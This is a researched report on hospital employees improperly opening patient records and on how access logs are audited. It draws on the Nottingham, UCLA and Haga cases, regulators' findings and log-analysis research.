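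Nottingham's main systems did not have a break-glass prompt, which would have asked staff for their reason when they opened a record. The trust's auditors surveyed other NHS trusts in 2025, and every trust that had replied by July had some form of break-glass prompt.

### What the investigation cost

On 13 February 2025 the trust set up a command group, which at first met twice a day. Nearly 15 months later the work was far from finished. Shehmar (2026) reports in *Third Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar*, dated 5 May, that disciplinary panels had heard the cases of four doctors and ten other staff, and that eight people had left before their hearings. Interviews about the surviving victims' records had been slow because some staff were on maternity leave and the trust couldn't trace some former employees. The trust was trying to recruit a team of investigators.

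A hospital that audits within days avoids some of this work, because staff can still remember what they were doing, most of them still work there, and the shift records are recent. UCLA had the same trouble in 2008, when many of the workers it identified late had already left.

### Why the counts differ

News reports have put the number of Nottingham staff who accessed the records of the three people who died at "over 90" and at 150. Neither figure is a count of snoopers. Healthcare Management's *Over 90 hospital staff accessed Nottingham attack victims' records* noted at the time that some of those 90 had legitimate reasons. The figure of 150 is probably 148 rounded up, the sum of the original 98 people and the 50 the trust found in a second search.

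| Date | Opened the records of the three who died | Opened the records of the three who survived |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | About 70 people, soon revised to about 90 | Not yet searched |
| July 2025 | 98 | 260 |
| May 2026 | 98, plus 50 from a second search | 542 more from a second search |

The trust needed a second search because the first had covered only five of its 455 computer systems. It had reasoned that every patient would appear in at least one of the five, and that most of the others held no patient data or served a single department. In late 2025 it searched those five again, including components it had missed, and added four more. UCLA had made a similar mistake with Farrah Fawcett, whose records a snooper viewed in systems the hospital had not been checking.

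Of the 50 newly found people, the Caldicott Guardian cleared eight at once because the log showed they had completed clinical tasks in the record. The rest had to explain their access, and by May the trust had sent five for formal investigation.

The trust's first audit, in February 2025, also left out the survivors. It covered only the records of the dead, because only their families had complained. On 20 March solicitors for two of the survivors, Wayne Birkett and Sharon Miller, wrote to ask about their clients' records. The Caldicott Guardian checked and found that staff had probably opened those improperly too. The trust then identified the third survivor, Marcin Gawronski, from media reports and found probable improper access to his records as well.

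It could have found this out a month earlier by checking everything else viewed by the staff who had opened the dead victims' records, because 22 of them had also opened the survivors' records.

The survivors' records are much harder to audit because these patients went on receiving treatment for months or years, and hundreds of staff had good reason to read their records. By May 2026 the trust had finished 142 interviews about the first batch of survivors' accesses, accepted 81 explanations and opened 61 formal investigations. It had not yet begun to investigate the further 542 people, and it expected to find that many of them had been doing their jobs.

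### Dismissals, and the warnings that came before

By late May 2026 the trust had dismissed 11 people. According to *Attacks survivors 'not considered' after data breach*, a report on the inquiry's hearing, four of them were nurses, one was another registered professional and six were other staff. Four doctors, five nurses and three others received final written warnings.

No doctor lost their job in that round, as none had at UCLA over the Spears records, but the evidence of unequal treatment is weaker here. Only four of the 23 people in these two groups were doctors, and if the trust had chosen the 11 people to dismiss at random, there would have been about a 1 in 18 chance that none were doctors. The trust said it wanted consistent sanctions, but it used panels with different members for doctors and for other staff.

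Other counts of the sanctions vary slightly. SC Media's *NHS staff warned of jail time for unauthorized patient data access* (2026) reports 14 warnings, which may include some that were not final. Rothera Bray's *Nottingham Attacks Survivors' Solicitor Responds To Unlawful Access Of Victims' Medical Records* (2026) attributes three dismissals and 14 warnings to Nottinghamshire Healthcare, the other trust. Both sources give 14 warnings, so someone may have mixed up the two trusts.

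The total number of dismissals at the hospital trust rose to 15 in mid-October, according to Carter's *Nottingham University Hospitals dismisses 15 over records access* (2026) and Cedar News' *NHS data breaches a 'disgrace', says health secretary* (2026).

The trust had warned its staff against snooping. Its policy said that a single breach of confidentiality could lead to dismissal. New employees received a sheet telling them not to open the records of family, friends or colleagues, and the trust required annual training, although not everyone completed it. In 2022, the year before the attack, the trust ran a poster campaign about data breaches after concerns about unauthorized access, and its data protection officer then reported the problem to the audit committee twice a year. Dozens of people still opened the victims' records, and none of them admitted it before the trust found them.

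The trust responded with more warnings. It sent all staff several messages in February and March 2025 and started a new campaign in July. The campaign's introductory article had almost 10,000 views, equal to about half the workforce, but later articles had between 200 and 300. In January 2026 the chief executive sent every employee a letter that they had to acknowledge.

Since early 2025 the trust has also checked the six victims' records every two weeks, and it has found no further improper access. The warnings may have worked, or staff may simply have known that the trust was now watching these six records. The checks provide little evidence about access to other patients' records. The trust's early comparison with similar trusts found that it had more data breaches, which could mean more snooping or better reporting.

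### Other British cases

Several other British cases had come to light by late 2026:

- In Cambridgeshire about 40 hospital staff opened the records of a seriously injured child without proper justification, and the hospital's investigation followed.
- The ICO cautioned a former health care worker over an attempt to sell the Princess of Wales's records. A caution is a formal warning that an offender accepts instead of being prosecuted.
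- In Bristol an inquiry is examining access to records as far back as 2016.
- In September a trust in the east of England suspended ten staff or removed them from duty over the records of a three-year-old boy who had died, according to The News International's *Ten NHS staff suspended after unauthorised access to medical records* (2026).

The attempted sale, like Lawanda Jackson's case at UCLA, shows why hospitals can't treat snooping as mere nosiness. The Nottingham trust found no evidence that staff had taken or passed on anything from the records, but it could not tell from its logs whether they had.

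In July 2026 the NHS began a national campaign warning staff that they could go to prison for snooping on patient records. Nottingham's experience suggests the campaign will have only a modest effect unless hospitals also check the access logs.

### The police and the courts

Staff at Nottinghamshire Police and in the courts also looked at material about the Nottingham victims without a work reason. The police and courts log access much as hospitals do, and their handling of the case helps explain the hospital's.

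The Nottingham Inquiry (2026) heard in April that on 14 June 2023, the day after the attacks, a district commander reported an officer for reading the incident log without a policing purpose. Detectives in the professional standards department, which investigates misconduct, were reluctant to go further. One wrote that if the department started looking, "there will be countless Officers that have looked without a policing purpose." The same day, the head of the department told senior officers that there was "no time to audit all checks on the system" and asked managers to remind their staff of the rules. Six days later she had to repeat the message, and she raised the idea of an amnesty.

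The force did carry out one audit, of access to Calocane's entry in the crime database, because it suspected a leak to the media. The audit exposed a front-counter clerk who had been looking up friends, family and other murder cases for more than a year, but only because she had also opened Calocane's entry.

The audit did not cover video footage. A volunteer officer who had no part in the investigation watched 12 recordings at home, some of which showed paramedics treating the dying victims. The force learned of this only because he reported himself, and no one else there reported themselves. In March 2026, after a complaint, the force decided to audit the footage, but by mid-April the audit had not started.

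The detectives' reasoning has some logic, because the unit that would have done the work had two researchers and one analyst, and every suspicious access they found would have required an investigation. But the same reasoning means that the more people snoop on a case, the less likely each of them is to be caught, which is the wrong way round. The hospital trust faced a bigger job and did it, although only after lawyers asked.

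The courts did better at finding the snooping. Their digital system for criminal case files has a page for each case listing everyone who has opened it, and any user can read that page. Court managers also appoint access coordinators, who are supposed to check the system every month. In January 2024 a check of the list for Calocane's case found improper access by probation staff, who share the system. The probation service spoke informally to three of them. A wider audit then found improper access by four of the courts' own staff. Two lost their jobs and a third resigned. The fourth was an intern, whom the courts service forgot to refer to the police until the following year.

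The courts' list is similar to the access report that HHS proposed for American patients in 2011, except that system users, not patients, can read it. Even with this list, the courts did not restrict the file until May 2025, 16 months after the first discovery.

### Who had the job of reading the log

| Organization | Who was reading the log | When it found improper access | When victims or families learned |
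|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool trust | Staff running a standard audit | Days after the attack | Almost two years later |
| Courts and probation | Staff checking the list for the case | 7 months after the attack | 11 months later, from the police |
| Nottingham hospital trust | Nobody, until a solicitor asked | 20 months after the attack | 8 days later |
| Nottinghamshire Police (video footage) | Nobody | Audit not begun after 34 months | Not applicable |

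All four organizations logged access and had rules against snooping. The main difference between the fast and slow ones was whether someone had the job of reading the log. Liverpool's audit was still reactive, since a news event triggered it, but it was a standard step that did not depend on a complaint. The Nottingham hospital had the same information and the technical means to search it, but nobody was responsible for doing so. It had no definition of a high-profile case until after the scandal. The definition it then adopted covers incidents that attract publicity and are "potentially damaging the reputation of the Trust," though the Trust's reputation is an odd basis for deciding whose privacy needs extra care.

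Four organizations are too few to rule out other explanations. The Liverpool trust may have had better software or a more alert manager. Its audit was not a reaction to the Nottingham hospital scandal, because it came about six months before the trust there discovered anything.

After the attack, the Liverpool patients waited longer than the Nottingham families to hear about the snooping, even though the Liverpool trust knew about it almost from the start. A hospital that finds snooping and keeps quiet can still discipline its staff and tighten its controls, but the patients lose the chance to ask questions. The Nottingham survivors' questions led to most of what is now known about access to their records.

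A standard audit after a major incident is also fairly easy, because auditors know which records to check. Catching someone who reads a neighbor's chart would mean monitoring all the records, and Nottingham doubted it could do that. Its systems add around 350 million database rows a day. Some years earlier, it had rejected FairWarning, a program that searches logs for suspicious access, because the program produced too many results. Shehmar also argued that a reviewer needs clinical knowledge to tell whether a particular specialist had a legitimate reason to view a particular patient's record.

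After the scandal the trust changed its mind, and in January 2026 it agreed to pay for a monitoring program from Imprivata to cover the three systems staff use most. It chose the program partly because of the experience of nearby Sherwood Forest Hospitals, where a team reviews the alerts as part of its normal work. By May, Nottingham had not decided how many people it would need to review alerts. It planned to turn the program on first and see how many it produced, and it expected to start with a backlog.

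## What inspections, surveys and interviews found about hospital auditing

The UCLA and Nottingham cases became public because a patient was famous or a crime had made the news, so it is hard to tell from them what an ordinary hospital does with its access log. Since 2012, inspectors, software researchers and privacy officials have looked more widely, some by sending questionnaires and others by visiting hospitals and counting how many records had been checked. Nearly all the hospitals they looked at kept a log good enough to identify a snooper's account, but the usual problem was that too few people read it.

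### An old survey of American hospitals

For *Not All Recommended Fraud Safeguards Have Been Implemented in Hospital EHR Technology* (2013), the US health department's Office of Inspector General sent a questionnaire to 864 American hospitals between October 2012 and January 2013, and 95 percent answered. The inspectors were interested in billing fraud, but hospitals use the same logs to catch employees who snoop in patient records.

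| What hospitals reported, 2012–13 | Share |
|---|---|
| The log records the user, date and time | 100% |
| The log records each access to a patient's record | 99% |
| The log records each export of a document | 81% |
| The log records when a user switches it off | 61% |
| Someone can delete the log | 44% |
| Someone can switch the log off | 33% |
| Someone can edit the log | 11% |
| The hospital analyzes its log data | 95% |
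| It does so monthly | 46% |
| It does so only as needed | 26% |

Hospitals said that only a few people, such as system administrators and software suppliers, could delete, edit or switch off the log. One supplier told the inspectors that any software programmer could delete it. These gaps make little difference to ordinary snooping, because a curious nurse can't alter the log. They matter much more for an administrator, who may be able to read any record and then remove the evidence.

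At 39 percent of hospitals, the log did not record when someone switched it off. An administrator at such a hospital could in principle switch off the log, read a patient's record and switch the log back on, leaving only a gap in the log. It is unclear how many of these hospitals were among the third where someone could switch the log off.

The suppliers gave a more favorable account than the hospitals. All four that the inspectors interviewed said that nobody could disable the log in their products, though one added that a programmer could. Some hospitals either misunderstood their own systems or used products from other companies. The inspectors did not check the hospitals' or the suppliers' answers.

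The survey also covered only hospitals that had earned federal incentive payments for using electronic records by March 2012. These were early adopters, and other hospitals at the time probably had weaker logs.

Federal rules have since dealt with some of this. To qualify for the payments, a hospital had to use a certified record system, and the systems in the survey only had to meet criteria from 2011. The current certification rule, *§170.315(d)(10) Auditing actions on health information*, requires the log to be on by default. The software must not be able to change, overwrite or delete entries, and it must be able to detect tampering. The 44 percent figure is therefore out of date, at least for certified products. The inspectors had recommended that the log run whenever the record system is in use, but the rule still allows a system to let a limited set of users turn it off.

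### Actions that the log missed

A log can run without interruption and still fail to record some events. Software researchers Jason King and Laurie Williams, with a colleague, tested whether the logs in three open-source record systems, OpenEMR, OpenMRS and Tolven eCHR, were good enough that a user could not plausibly deny having done something.

The researchers checked each system against a list of 16 general kinds of event that professional guidelines tell developers to log. They also wrote 58 tests of specific actions, based on the criteria of a body that certified record systems. All three systems had a marked shortage of audit records that an investigator could easily find and read.

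King and Williams blamed part of the problem on vague guidelines. *Log Your CRUD* (2014), their later talk on how to design logs, contrasts a general event such as "view data" with a specific one such as "view demographics data." (CRUD stands for create, read, update and delete, the four things a user can do to stored information.) A programmer told to log views of data has to decide what counts as data. They may log views of test results but forget the page with the patient's home address, which a snooper trying to find an ex-wife would want.

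Large American hospitals mostly buy commercial systems, so these results apply to them only loosely. But the Inspector General's survey suggests that commercial logs had gaps too. Nearly one in five hospitals had a log that missed exports, which are one of the few ways of taking information out that a log could catch. Only 27 percent required users to give a reason before exporting, transferring or printing patient data.

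Certification has also become more specific on this point. *Auditable events and tamper resistance*, federal guidance on a companion rule, requires systems to record any change to a user's privileges, including when an account is created or a user moves to a new role. An investigator can use these entries to find out whether someone gave themselves access before looking at a patient's record.

### What "analyzing" the log meant

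In the survey, 95 percent of hospitals analyzed their logs, but 26 percent did so only as needed, which is reactive auditing. The answers also don't show whether a hospital that answered "monthly" ran software over every access or printed out a few patients' logs for a manager to skim.

All eight hospitals visited said they used the log to protect privacy, for example by looking for unauthorized views of the records of a celebrity, a relative or a fellow employee. Such views are easy to find because the hospital knows which records to watch or can match surnames. None of the hospitals used the log to look for fraud.

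Hospitals told the inspectors that they had too few staff to analyze the log, had received no guides to it from suppliers, and could not always interpret it. The suppliers said hospitals seldom asked for more training. King and Williams cite another survey in which 52 percent of respondents said their organizations lacked adequate tools for monitoring improper access to patient data. This is consistent with the 95 percent figure, because a hospital can analyze its log every month with inadequate tools.

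### Haga Hospital's six files a year

Dutch regulators asked a more useful question, which was how many patients' logs a hospital had actually checked.

After receiving reports about staff access to patient records, the Dutch data protection authority, then called the CBP, inspected several care institutions. In its report on access to records inside care institutions, *Toegang tot digitale patiëntendossiers binnen zorginstellingen* (2013), it said that none of them checked all its logs systematically. At most they checked the uses of break-the-glass, and usually only by sampling or after a complaint. The CBP held that this broke Dutch data protection law, so from 2013 hospitals could have known what the regulator expected.

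In January 2018 a Dutch celebrity was a patient at Haga Hospital in The Hague, and 197 employees opened the patient's record. The hospital at first judged that 100 of them had no good reason to, and later revised the figure to 85, or 43 percent. That is close to the two in five at Nottingham.

The regulator, by then renamed the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, sent four inspectors to Haga in October 2018 and published their findings in *Toegang tot digitale patiëntdossiers door medewerkers van het HagaZiekenhuis* (2019). Haga did rather well in most respects. It limited access by role and department, logged every access, trained its staff in confidentiality, and showed a break-the-glass prompt when an employee looked up a patient unknown to their department. But the inspectors found that staff could log in with only a password and that the hospital hardly ever checked the log.

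At Haga, 85 employees snooped on one patient even though the hospital had most of the recommended controls. But the prompt may not have been much of an obstacle in January, because the hospital discovered in April that it had given many employees overly broad permissions, and those employees would not have seen it.

Between January and October 2018, Haga made one proactive check, of the celebrity's file, after noticing how many people had opened it. It checked six more files because patients or employees asked, and found nothing wrong in them. Its policy was to check one randomly chosen patient's log every two months. It told the inspectors it had not done this because the celebrity case and its aftermath had kept everyone busy.

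Even checking six files a year would have caught few snoopers. Haga had 28,500 admissions in 2017, plus 52,000 emergency consultations and 158,000 first outpatient visits. An admitted patient's record would have had roughly a 1 in 4,750 chance of being in the year's sample. Lawanda Jackson at UCLA opened the records of about 230 patients a year. A snooper who did the same at Haga would have had only about a 5 percent chance each year of having one of those records sampled.

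Haga said it checked so few files because each one took so long. A member of staff had to produce the log, fill in missing details, work out who had been treating the patient, and then decide whether the person on each line belonged to that team. This took about eight hours per patient, which Haga estimated was between a third and a half of the total, since several people then had to investigate the doubtful cases. A full check therefore took 16 to 24 hours, and the six planned checks came to about three weeks of one person's time per year.

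At that speed, checking one admission in a hundred would take three or four full-time employees, which a large hospital could afford. No hospital would pay for the several hundred needed to check every admission by hand.

In *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2019), its decision to fine the Haga hospital, the regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens called a handful of checks a year plainly inadequate. It wanted systematic checks aimed at the riskier accesses, and told Haga to keep up with the available technology. Haga had promised to review every use of break-the-glass weekly, which the regulator accepted as enough for those records. But the hospital also had to find misuse by staff who never saw the prompt because their permissions already covered the patient. Most of the hard cases are of this kind, such as a nurse reading about a neighbor on her own ward.

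The regulator fined Haga €460,000 for the weak login and the unread logs together, and ordered it to improve by October 2, 2019 or face further payments, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Haga fined for inadequate internal security of patient records* (2019). Another Dutch hospital, OLVG in Amsterdam, had the same faults. Dissent's *The Netherlands* (2021) relays that the regulator fined OLVG €440,000 after complaints led it to examine the hospital's login and its checks on access.

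### Two American settlements

American regulators have also punished hospitals for not reading their logs. In 2017 Memorial Healthcare System, a hospital group in Florida, paid OCR $5.5 million. The login of a former employee at an affiliated doctor's office had stayed active, and someone used it to open patient records for about a year. HIPAA requires hospitals to review their logs regularly, but Memorial was not doing so and did not notice.

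Use of a former employee's account should have been one of the easiest patterns to find, because a clerk with no medical knowledge can catch it by comparing the log with a list of people who have left. At Memorial, the former employee had worked for a doctor's office, so the hospitals depended on that office to tell them about the departure. Huping Zhou's account at UCLA also stayed active after his job ended, but the hospital was his employer and did not have that excuse.

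In the other settlement, Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State agreed in 2023 to pay $240,000 after 23 security guards in its emergency department allegedly opened the records of 419 patients, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. The guards could see names, addresses, insurance details and some notes about treatment. The hospital did not admit guilt, and OCR was to monitor it for two years.

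Guards rarely need a patient's chart, so reviewers at Yakima would not have needed the clinical knowledge that Nottingham's medical director thought essential. A rule that flagged every chart a guard opened would have produced few false alarms. It would have been even simpler not to give guards access, and a compliance consultant told the magazine that nobody had ever been able to explain to him why they should have it.

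OCR learned about Yakima from a breach report, so the hospital had to notice the snooping first. If guards had read charts for years at a hospital that never checked, it would have had nothing to report. Enforcement cases can show how auditing fails, but they are a poor guide to how often, because the hospitals with the worst auditing may never appear among them.

### Alerts that nobody has time to check

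Many hospitals now have software that does what Haga's staff did by hand. It compares each access with appointments, wards and staff lists. When something looks odd, it raises an alert that somebody then has to investigate.

Nicola Byrne, England's National Data Guardian, advises the health service on confidentiality. She and her team held interviews and workshops with the information governance staff and Caldicott Guardians who do this work, to find out how it was going. *The difficult reality of inappropriate access to health and care records* (2026), published at the end of November, groups their answers into nine themes. Byrne meant the work to improve understanding of the problem and deliberately made no recommendations.

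Participants described organizations that had bought monitoring software but did not always have the staff to investigate what it flagged. Checking an alert takes time and expertise, just as Haga's reviews did. American hospitals had already listed a staff shortage among their main obstacles in 2012, so this complaint has persisted through at least one generation of software. The software shifts the work from finding suspicious accesses to checking them, so a hospital that budgets only for the software probably doesn't improve its chances of catching anyone by much.

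They also said that hospitals often detected incidents reactively, when a patient raised a concern or a colleague noticed something. Hospitals with monitoring software often seem to rely on complaints, as Nottingham did without such software.

The interviews also revealed friction between privacy and personnel teams. Byrne reports that the two often have different priorities when handling a breach, because they work under different rules and pressures. Conflict could arise because a privacy officer wants to establish quickly what a snooper saw and tell the patient, while a personnel manager has to follow a disciplinary procedure that will stand up if the employee contests a dismissal. The personnel manager may also worry about losing a nurse from a ward that is already short of them. If the personnel side wins too often, staff who read the log may start to doubt that the work is worthwhile.

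This part of the study may be one-sided because the participants worked in privacy. Personnel managers might describe the same disagreements as privacy officers wanting to fire people based on a log entry. Interviews like these can identify problems that outsiders would miss, but they can't measure how common each one is. Participants who complain of too few staff also have an interest in getting more, although the Nottingham trust's backlog makes the complaint easy to believe.

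Byrne argues that improper access is a systemic problem and that talk of a few bad apples doesn't help. She took up the subject because of a patient whose information someone had used to do deliberate harm, and whose complaint seemed to have received a weak response. She also stresses that cases vary widely. A nurse who checks whether a former patient has recovered and a man who looks up his ex-partner's new address have both opened a record without a work reason, but few people would want the hospital to treat them alike.

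Organizations also treat similar cases differently. Liverpool dismissed nobody, while Nottingham dismissed 15 people. In the summer, UKCGC's *Newsletter* (2026), from the UK council of Caldicott Guardians, reported that national bodies were looking at ways to make the handling of breaches more consistent.

### What 300 reports can and cannot measure

On November 12, 2026, the ICO published the closest thing Britain has to a national count of unauthorized access to patient records. Health organizations sent it more than 300 reports between January 1 and mid-October, according to *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026). That figure excludes reports the ICO had not yet assessed. The ICO had prosecuted 16 health care workers for unlawfully accessing records in the previous ten years.

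At that pace, there would be about 380 reports a year, against an average of fewer than two prosecutions. The comparison is rough because reports were probably rarer in earlier years, the police can bring their own cases, and improper access is a crime only if the person acted knowingly or recklessly. Even so, British snoopers seem to have about as little reason to fear prosecution as American ones had in 2008.

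On the same day, Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, wrote to more than 200 health service leaders. He asked each to confirm personally that their organization controlled who could see records, monitored for suspicious access, made the rules clear to staff and investigated promptly. Leaders who had not reviewed these arrangements in the past six months had three months to do so. The letter is a sensible way to get leaders' attention, but it relies on hospitals' own accounts, as the American survey did. A Dutch-style request for the number of patient logs checked last year would have been harder to answer vaguely.

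The 300 reports don't tell us how much snooping there is. For an incident to enter the count, someone has to snoop, the hospital has to notice, and the hospital has to decide to report it. Suppose that two hospitals report everything they find:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents of snooping in a year | 200 | 40 |
| Share the hospital detects | 2% | 50% |
| Reports to the regulator | 4 | 20 |

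Hospital B has a fifth as much snooping as Hospital A but five times as many reports. A newspaper that ranked hospitals by reports would list Hospital B as the worst, and its managers might decide to look less hard for snooping.

Reporting habits also change. NHS England's *Preventing unlawful access to patient records*, a 2026 letter to hospital trusts, says they must consider reporting unlawful access to the ICO and the police, so trusts that used to deal with such cases quietly may now report them. If the letter also improves monitoring, trusts should find more snooping, and next year's count could double even if snooping falls.

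Nor does each report stand for one snooper. Nottingham's Caldicott Guardian told the ICO about 20 to 30 improper accesses in one go.

The reports can't establish how rare inappropriate access is or whether it is increasing, so people who speak confidently about the trend are guessing. In June, Arnold (2026) wrote in *Curiosity is not an excuse* that inappropriate access is rare and that recent cases point to a worrying trend. Both claims may be true, but Byrne's conclusion that the true scale is unknown fits the evidence better. Arnold also called timely reminders from senior leaders an effective deterrent, but gave no figures.

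American figures have the same problem. A consultant whose company sells compliance software told The Hospitalist in 2023 that snooping was "absolutely growing." The magazine also reported that breaches affecting fewer than 500 people, the group that includes most snooping, rose by only 5 percent between 2017 and 2021. That group also includes other kinds of breaches, and the count leaves out any that hospitals didn't notice, so the consultant could still be right.

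A regulator could estimate how common snooping is by choosing patients at random and having someone check every access to their records to the same standard each year. The Dutch regulator was right that random checks are a poor way to catch snoopers, but they suit this purpose because the sample does not depend on who complained or which patient was famous.

At Haga's speed, reviewing 100 patients' files would take 1,600 to 2,400 hours, or a little over a year of one person's work. If reviewers found snooping in ten of the files, the true share of patients affected would probably be between about 5 and 18 percent. That range is wide, but it would be a far better basis for policy than a count of reports. The estimate would still be too low, because reviewers would clear a nurse who treated a patient on Monday and reopened the file on Friday out of curiosity.

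## What studies of real access logs show

To spot improper use in an access log, a hospital first has to know what proper use looks like. In 2018, monitoring software at Johns Hopkins, a hospital group based in Baltimore, was analyzing over 30 million accesses a day, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Don’t Access That Medical Record If You Don’t Have To* (2018). That is too many for people to review, so researchers who study real logs have mostly looked for ways to filter out ordinary accesses and leave reviewers a manageable number.

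### When the exception is routine

One way to narrow an audit is to have staff mark unusual accesses themselves. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a Norwegian hospital record system that did this. Staff could open the records their permissions covered and used an exception route, similar to break-the-glass, for the rest. In principle, exceptions would be rare, and an auditor could read only those.

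Røstad and Edsberg found that the exceptions were too frequent and too widespread to be called exceptions. A 2021 review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, gives figures from a Norwegian study that is probably theirs. Staff had authorized themselves to open about half of some 100,000 patient records, and about 45 percent of users had done so. Many of the reasons they gave were ready-made or uninformative, and the researchers judged that auditing the log for misuse was not feasible.

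If every snooper at such a hospital had to use the exception route, the exceptions would include all the snooping, but an auditor would have to check about 50,000 patients' records. That would take about five months of full-time work at one minute per patient, and Haga Hospital's reviewers needed 16 to 24 hours for a single patient.

Constant prompts also make the reasons staff give less useful. A nurse who sees the prompt ten times a shift will probably pick whichever reason is quickest, and a snooper can pick the same one. The hospital could show the prompt less often by widening everyone's permissions, but then more snoopers would never see it, as happened at Haga.

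A Norwegian student thesis, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. At a large hospital, checking even a few percent of the exceptions would be a very large job. The thesis favored basing access on decisions about a patient's care instead of the employee's role, which would probably reduce exceptions and the time staff spend unblocking records. The simulated hospital was fictional, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

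### Finding the reason elsewhere in the database

University of Michigan computer scientists Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) argued in *Explanation-Based Auditing* that staff should not have to type a reason for opening a record, because the hospital usually has it already. If Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, the appointment explains why Dr. Dave opened her record. Their program explains as many accesses as it can from the hospital's other data, so that a reviewer can concentrate on the rest.

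They illustrate it with four people who opened Alice's record:

| Time of access | User | Explanation from other data |
|---|---|---|
| January 3, 10:16 | Nurse Nick | Works with Dr. Dave, who had an appointment with Alice |
| January 3, 11:22 | Dr. Dave | Had an appointment with Alice |
| January 3, 17:09 | Radiologist Ron | Reviewed Alice's x-rays for Dr. Dave |
| April 28, 14:29 | Surgeon Sam | Operated on Alice after Dr. Dave referred her |

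For each log entry, the program looks up the patient in the hospital's tables of appointments, visits, notes, lab tests, medicines and x-rays, where each entry also names an employee. If that employee is the one who opened the record, the program treats the access as explained. Otherwise it checks whether the two employees work together, which would also explain the access. If neither check links the patient to the person who opened the record, the access stays unexplained.

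Write an access as a pair (*p*, *u*), where user *u* opened the record of patient *p*. The two most basic rules are then:

- **Appointment:** some appointment *a* has patient(*a*) = *p* and doctor(*a*) = *u*.
- **Shared department:** some appointment *a* has patient(*a*) = *p*, and doctor(*a*) works in the same department as *u*.

The chain has to reach *u*. That Alice had an appointment with somebody does not explain why Dr. Dave in particular opened her record.

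An administrator could write such rules by hand, but few know every reason staff have for opening records. Fabbri and LeFevre therefore wrote a search program that builds chains one link at a time and drops any chain that accounts for less than 1 percent of the accesses. The program still finds every chain that meets this threshold, because adding a link can never increase the number of accesses a chain accounts for. From six days of data, the program produced 277 rules, few enough for an administrator to read and remove any that make no sense.

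### Working out who works with whom

A nurse's access to a record is harder to explain than a doctor's, because hospitals usually schedule the appointment with the doctor and leave the nurse out of the entry. Michigan also gave doctors and nurses different department codes even when they worked side by side, so the codes didn't show who worked together. Fabbri and LeFevre instead inferred working groups from the log, reasoning that people who open the same records probably work together.

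The researchers scored each pair of employees. For every patient whose record both had opened, they added 1/*n*² to the pair's score, where *n* is the number of employees who had opened that record. Suppose employees 0, 1 and 2 opened patient A's record, and only 0 and 2 opened patient B's. The pair 0 and 2 scores 1/9 + 1/4, or 0.36, while the pair 0 and 1 scores 1/9, or 0.11. A shared patient counts for much more when few employees opened the record than when many did. A standard clustering algorithm then sorted the employees into groups whose members had high scores with each other.

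The data contained no names, so the researchers could not check the groups systematically, but those they inspected looked right. One group consisted of cancer center staff. Another, in psychiatric care, included medical students, who were rotating through the department that week.

Since the groups come from the log, snooping can affect them. The formula limits this effect when many people snoop on one celebrity. Any two of the 53 people who opened Britney Spears's records at UCLA would have received a score of less than 0.0004 from it. Two clerks who regularly looked up the same obscure neighbors would score far higher, and the program might then accept one clerk's work with a patient as a reason for the other to open that patient's record.

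### How much the program explained

Fabbri and LeFevre tested the method on one week of the Michigan log, which held about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 employees to the records of 124,000 patients. The average employee opened about 40 patients' records that week, and the average record had four readers.

A few simple rules explained 90 percent of the 4.5 million accesses that week. An access counted as explained if an appointment, visit or note named the employee, or if the employee had opened the same record before. Repeat accesses made up nearly all of the explained ones. There were only about 500,000 different pairs of employee and patient, so about 4 million accesses, or 89 percent, were repeats. Appointments, visits and notes explained about 11 percent of the accesses in which an employee opened a patient's record for the first time that week.

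First accesses are the ones that matter for catching snoopers, and explaining them took more data. These are the results for the seventh day, using what the program had learned from the first six:

| Links the program could use | Share of first accesses explained |
|---|---|
| An appointment, visit or note naming the employee | 13% |
| The same, plus lab, medicine and x-ray entries naming the employee | 34% |
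| Longer chains, typically joining two kinds of entry | 51% |
| Chains through working groups | 73% |

The researchers asked for the lab, medicine and x-ray data only after noticing that many unexplained accesses came from radiology, pathology and pharmacy, whose staff serve the whole hospital and rarely have appointments with patients. Some gaps remained because the hospital supplied only part of its data. For about a quarter of the first accesses that week, the appointments, visits and notes contained nothing about the patient.

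With the working groups and the repeat rule, the program explained over 94 percent of all accesses on the seventh day. At that rate, up to 270,000 accesses in a week of the Michigan log would remain unexplained. Reviewing that many in a week, at one minute each, would take more than 110 people working full-time.

Fabbri later founded Maize Analytics to sell software based on this work. *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), a summary he presented at an Internet2 workshop, reports that the product filters out 95 to 99 percent of accesses. That figure comes from the seller, but even filtering out 99 percent of Johns Hopkins' 30 million daily accesses would leave 300,000 a day. Johns Hopkins' software may count smaller actions than the Michigan log did, which would make the remainder look larger than it is.

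### Errors in both directions

The program leaves many proper accesses unexplained. At Michigan, the departments with the most unexplained accesses included anesthesiology, the medical records office, and a team of nurses who help place intravenous lines throughout the hospital. The data did not record why each of these nurses had treated a patient. A reviewer who treated every unexplained access as suspicious would therefore start by questioning the people whose work takes them to the most patients.

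The opposite error is to explain an access that was improper. To measure it, Fabbri and LeFevre paired employees and patients at random to create as many fake accesses as the real log contained, and mixed them in. A program that explained every access in the mixed log would have been right 50 percent of the time. When they used the broadest working groups with appointments, visits and notes, over 90 percent of the first accesses that the program explained were real. When they added lab, medicine and x-ray data, that fell to 66 percent. The added data helps explain a pharmacist's legitimate accesses, but it also creates more links between other employees and patients they never treated.

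Real snooping is probably harder to distinguish from legitimate access than the invented accesses were. A random pairing of employee and patient at Michigan had only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of matching one in the real log. Snoopers, however, choose people they know, such as a colleague or a patient down the corridor, and are more likely to share a department or working group with whoever is treating that person. The test therefore probably understates how often the program would find a legitimate reason for snooping.

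A worse flaw of the repeat rule is that it counts a snooper's repeat accesses as explained by the first. Lawanda Jackson opened Farrah Fawcett's records more often than Fawcett's doctors did, and the rule would have counted all but her first access as explained. Counting a repeat as explained only when the first access had its own explanation would fix this, but reviewers would have more accesses to check.

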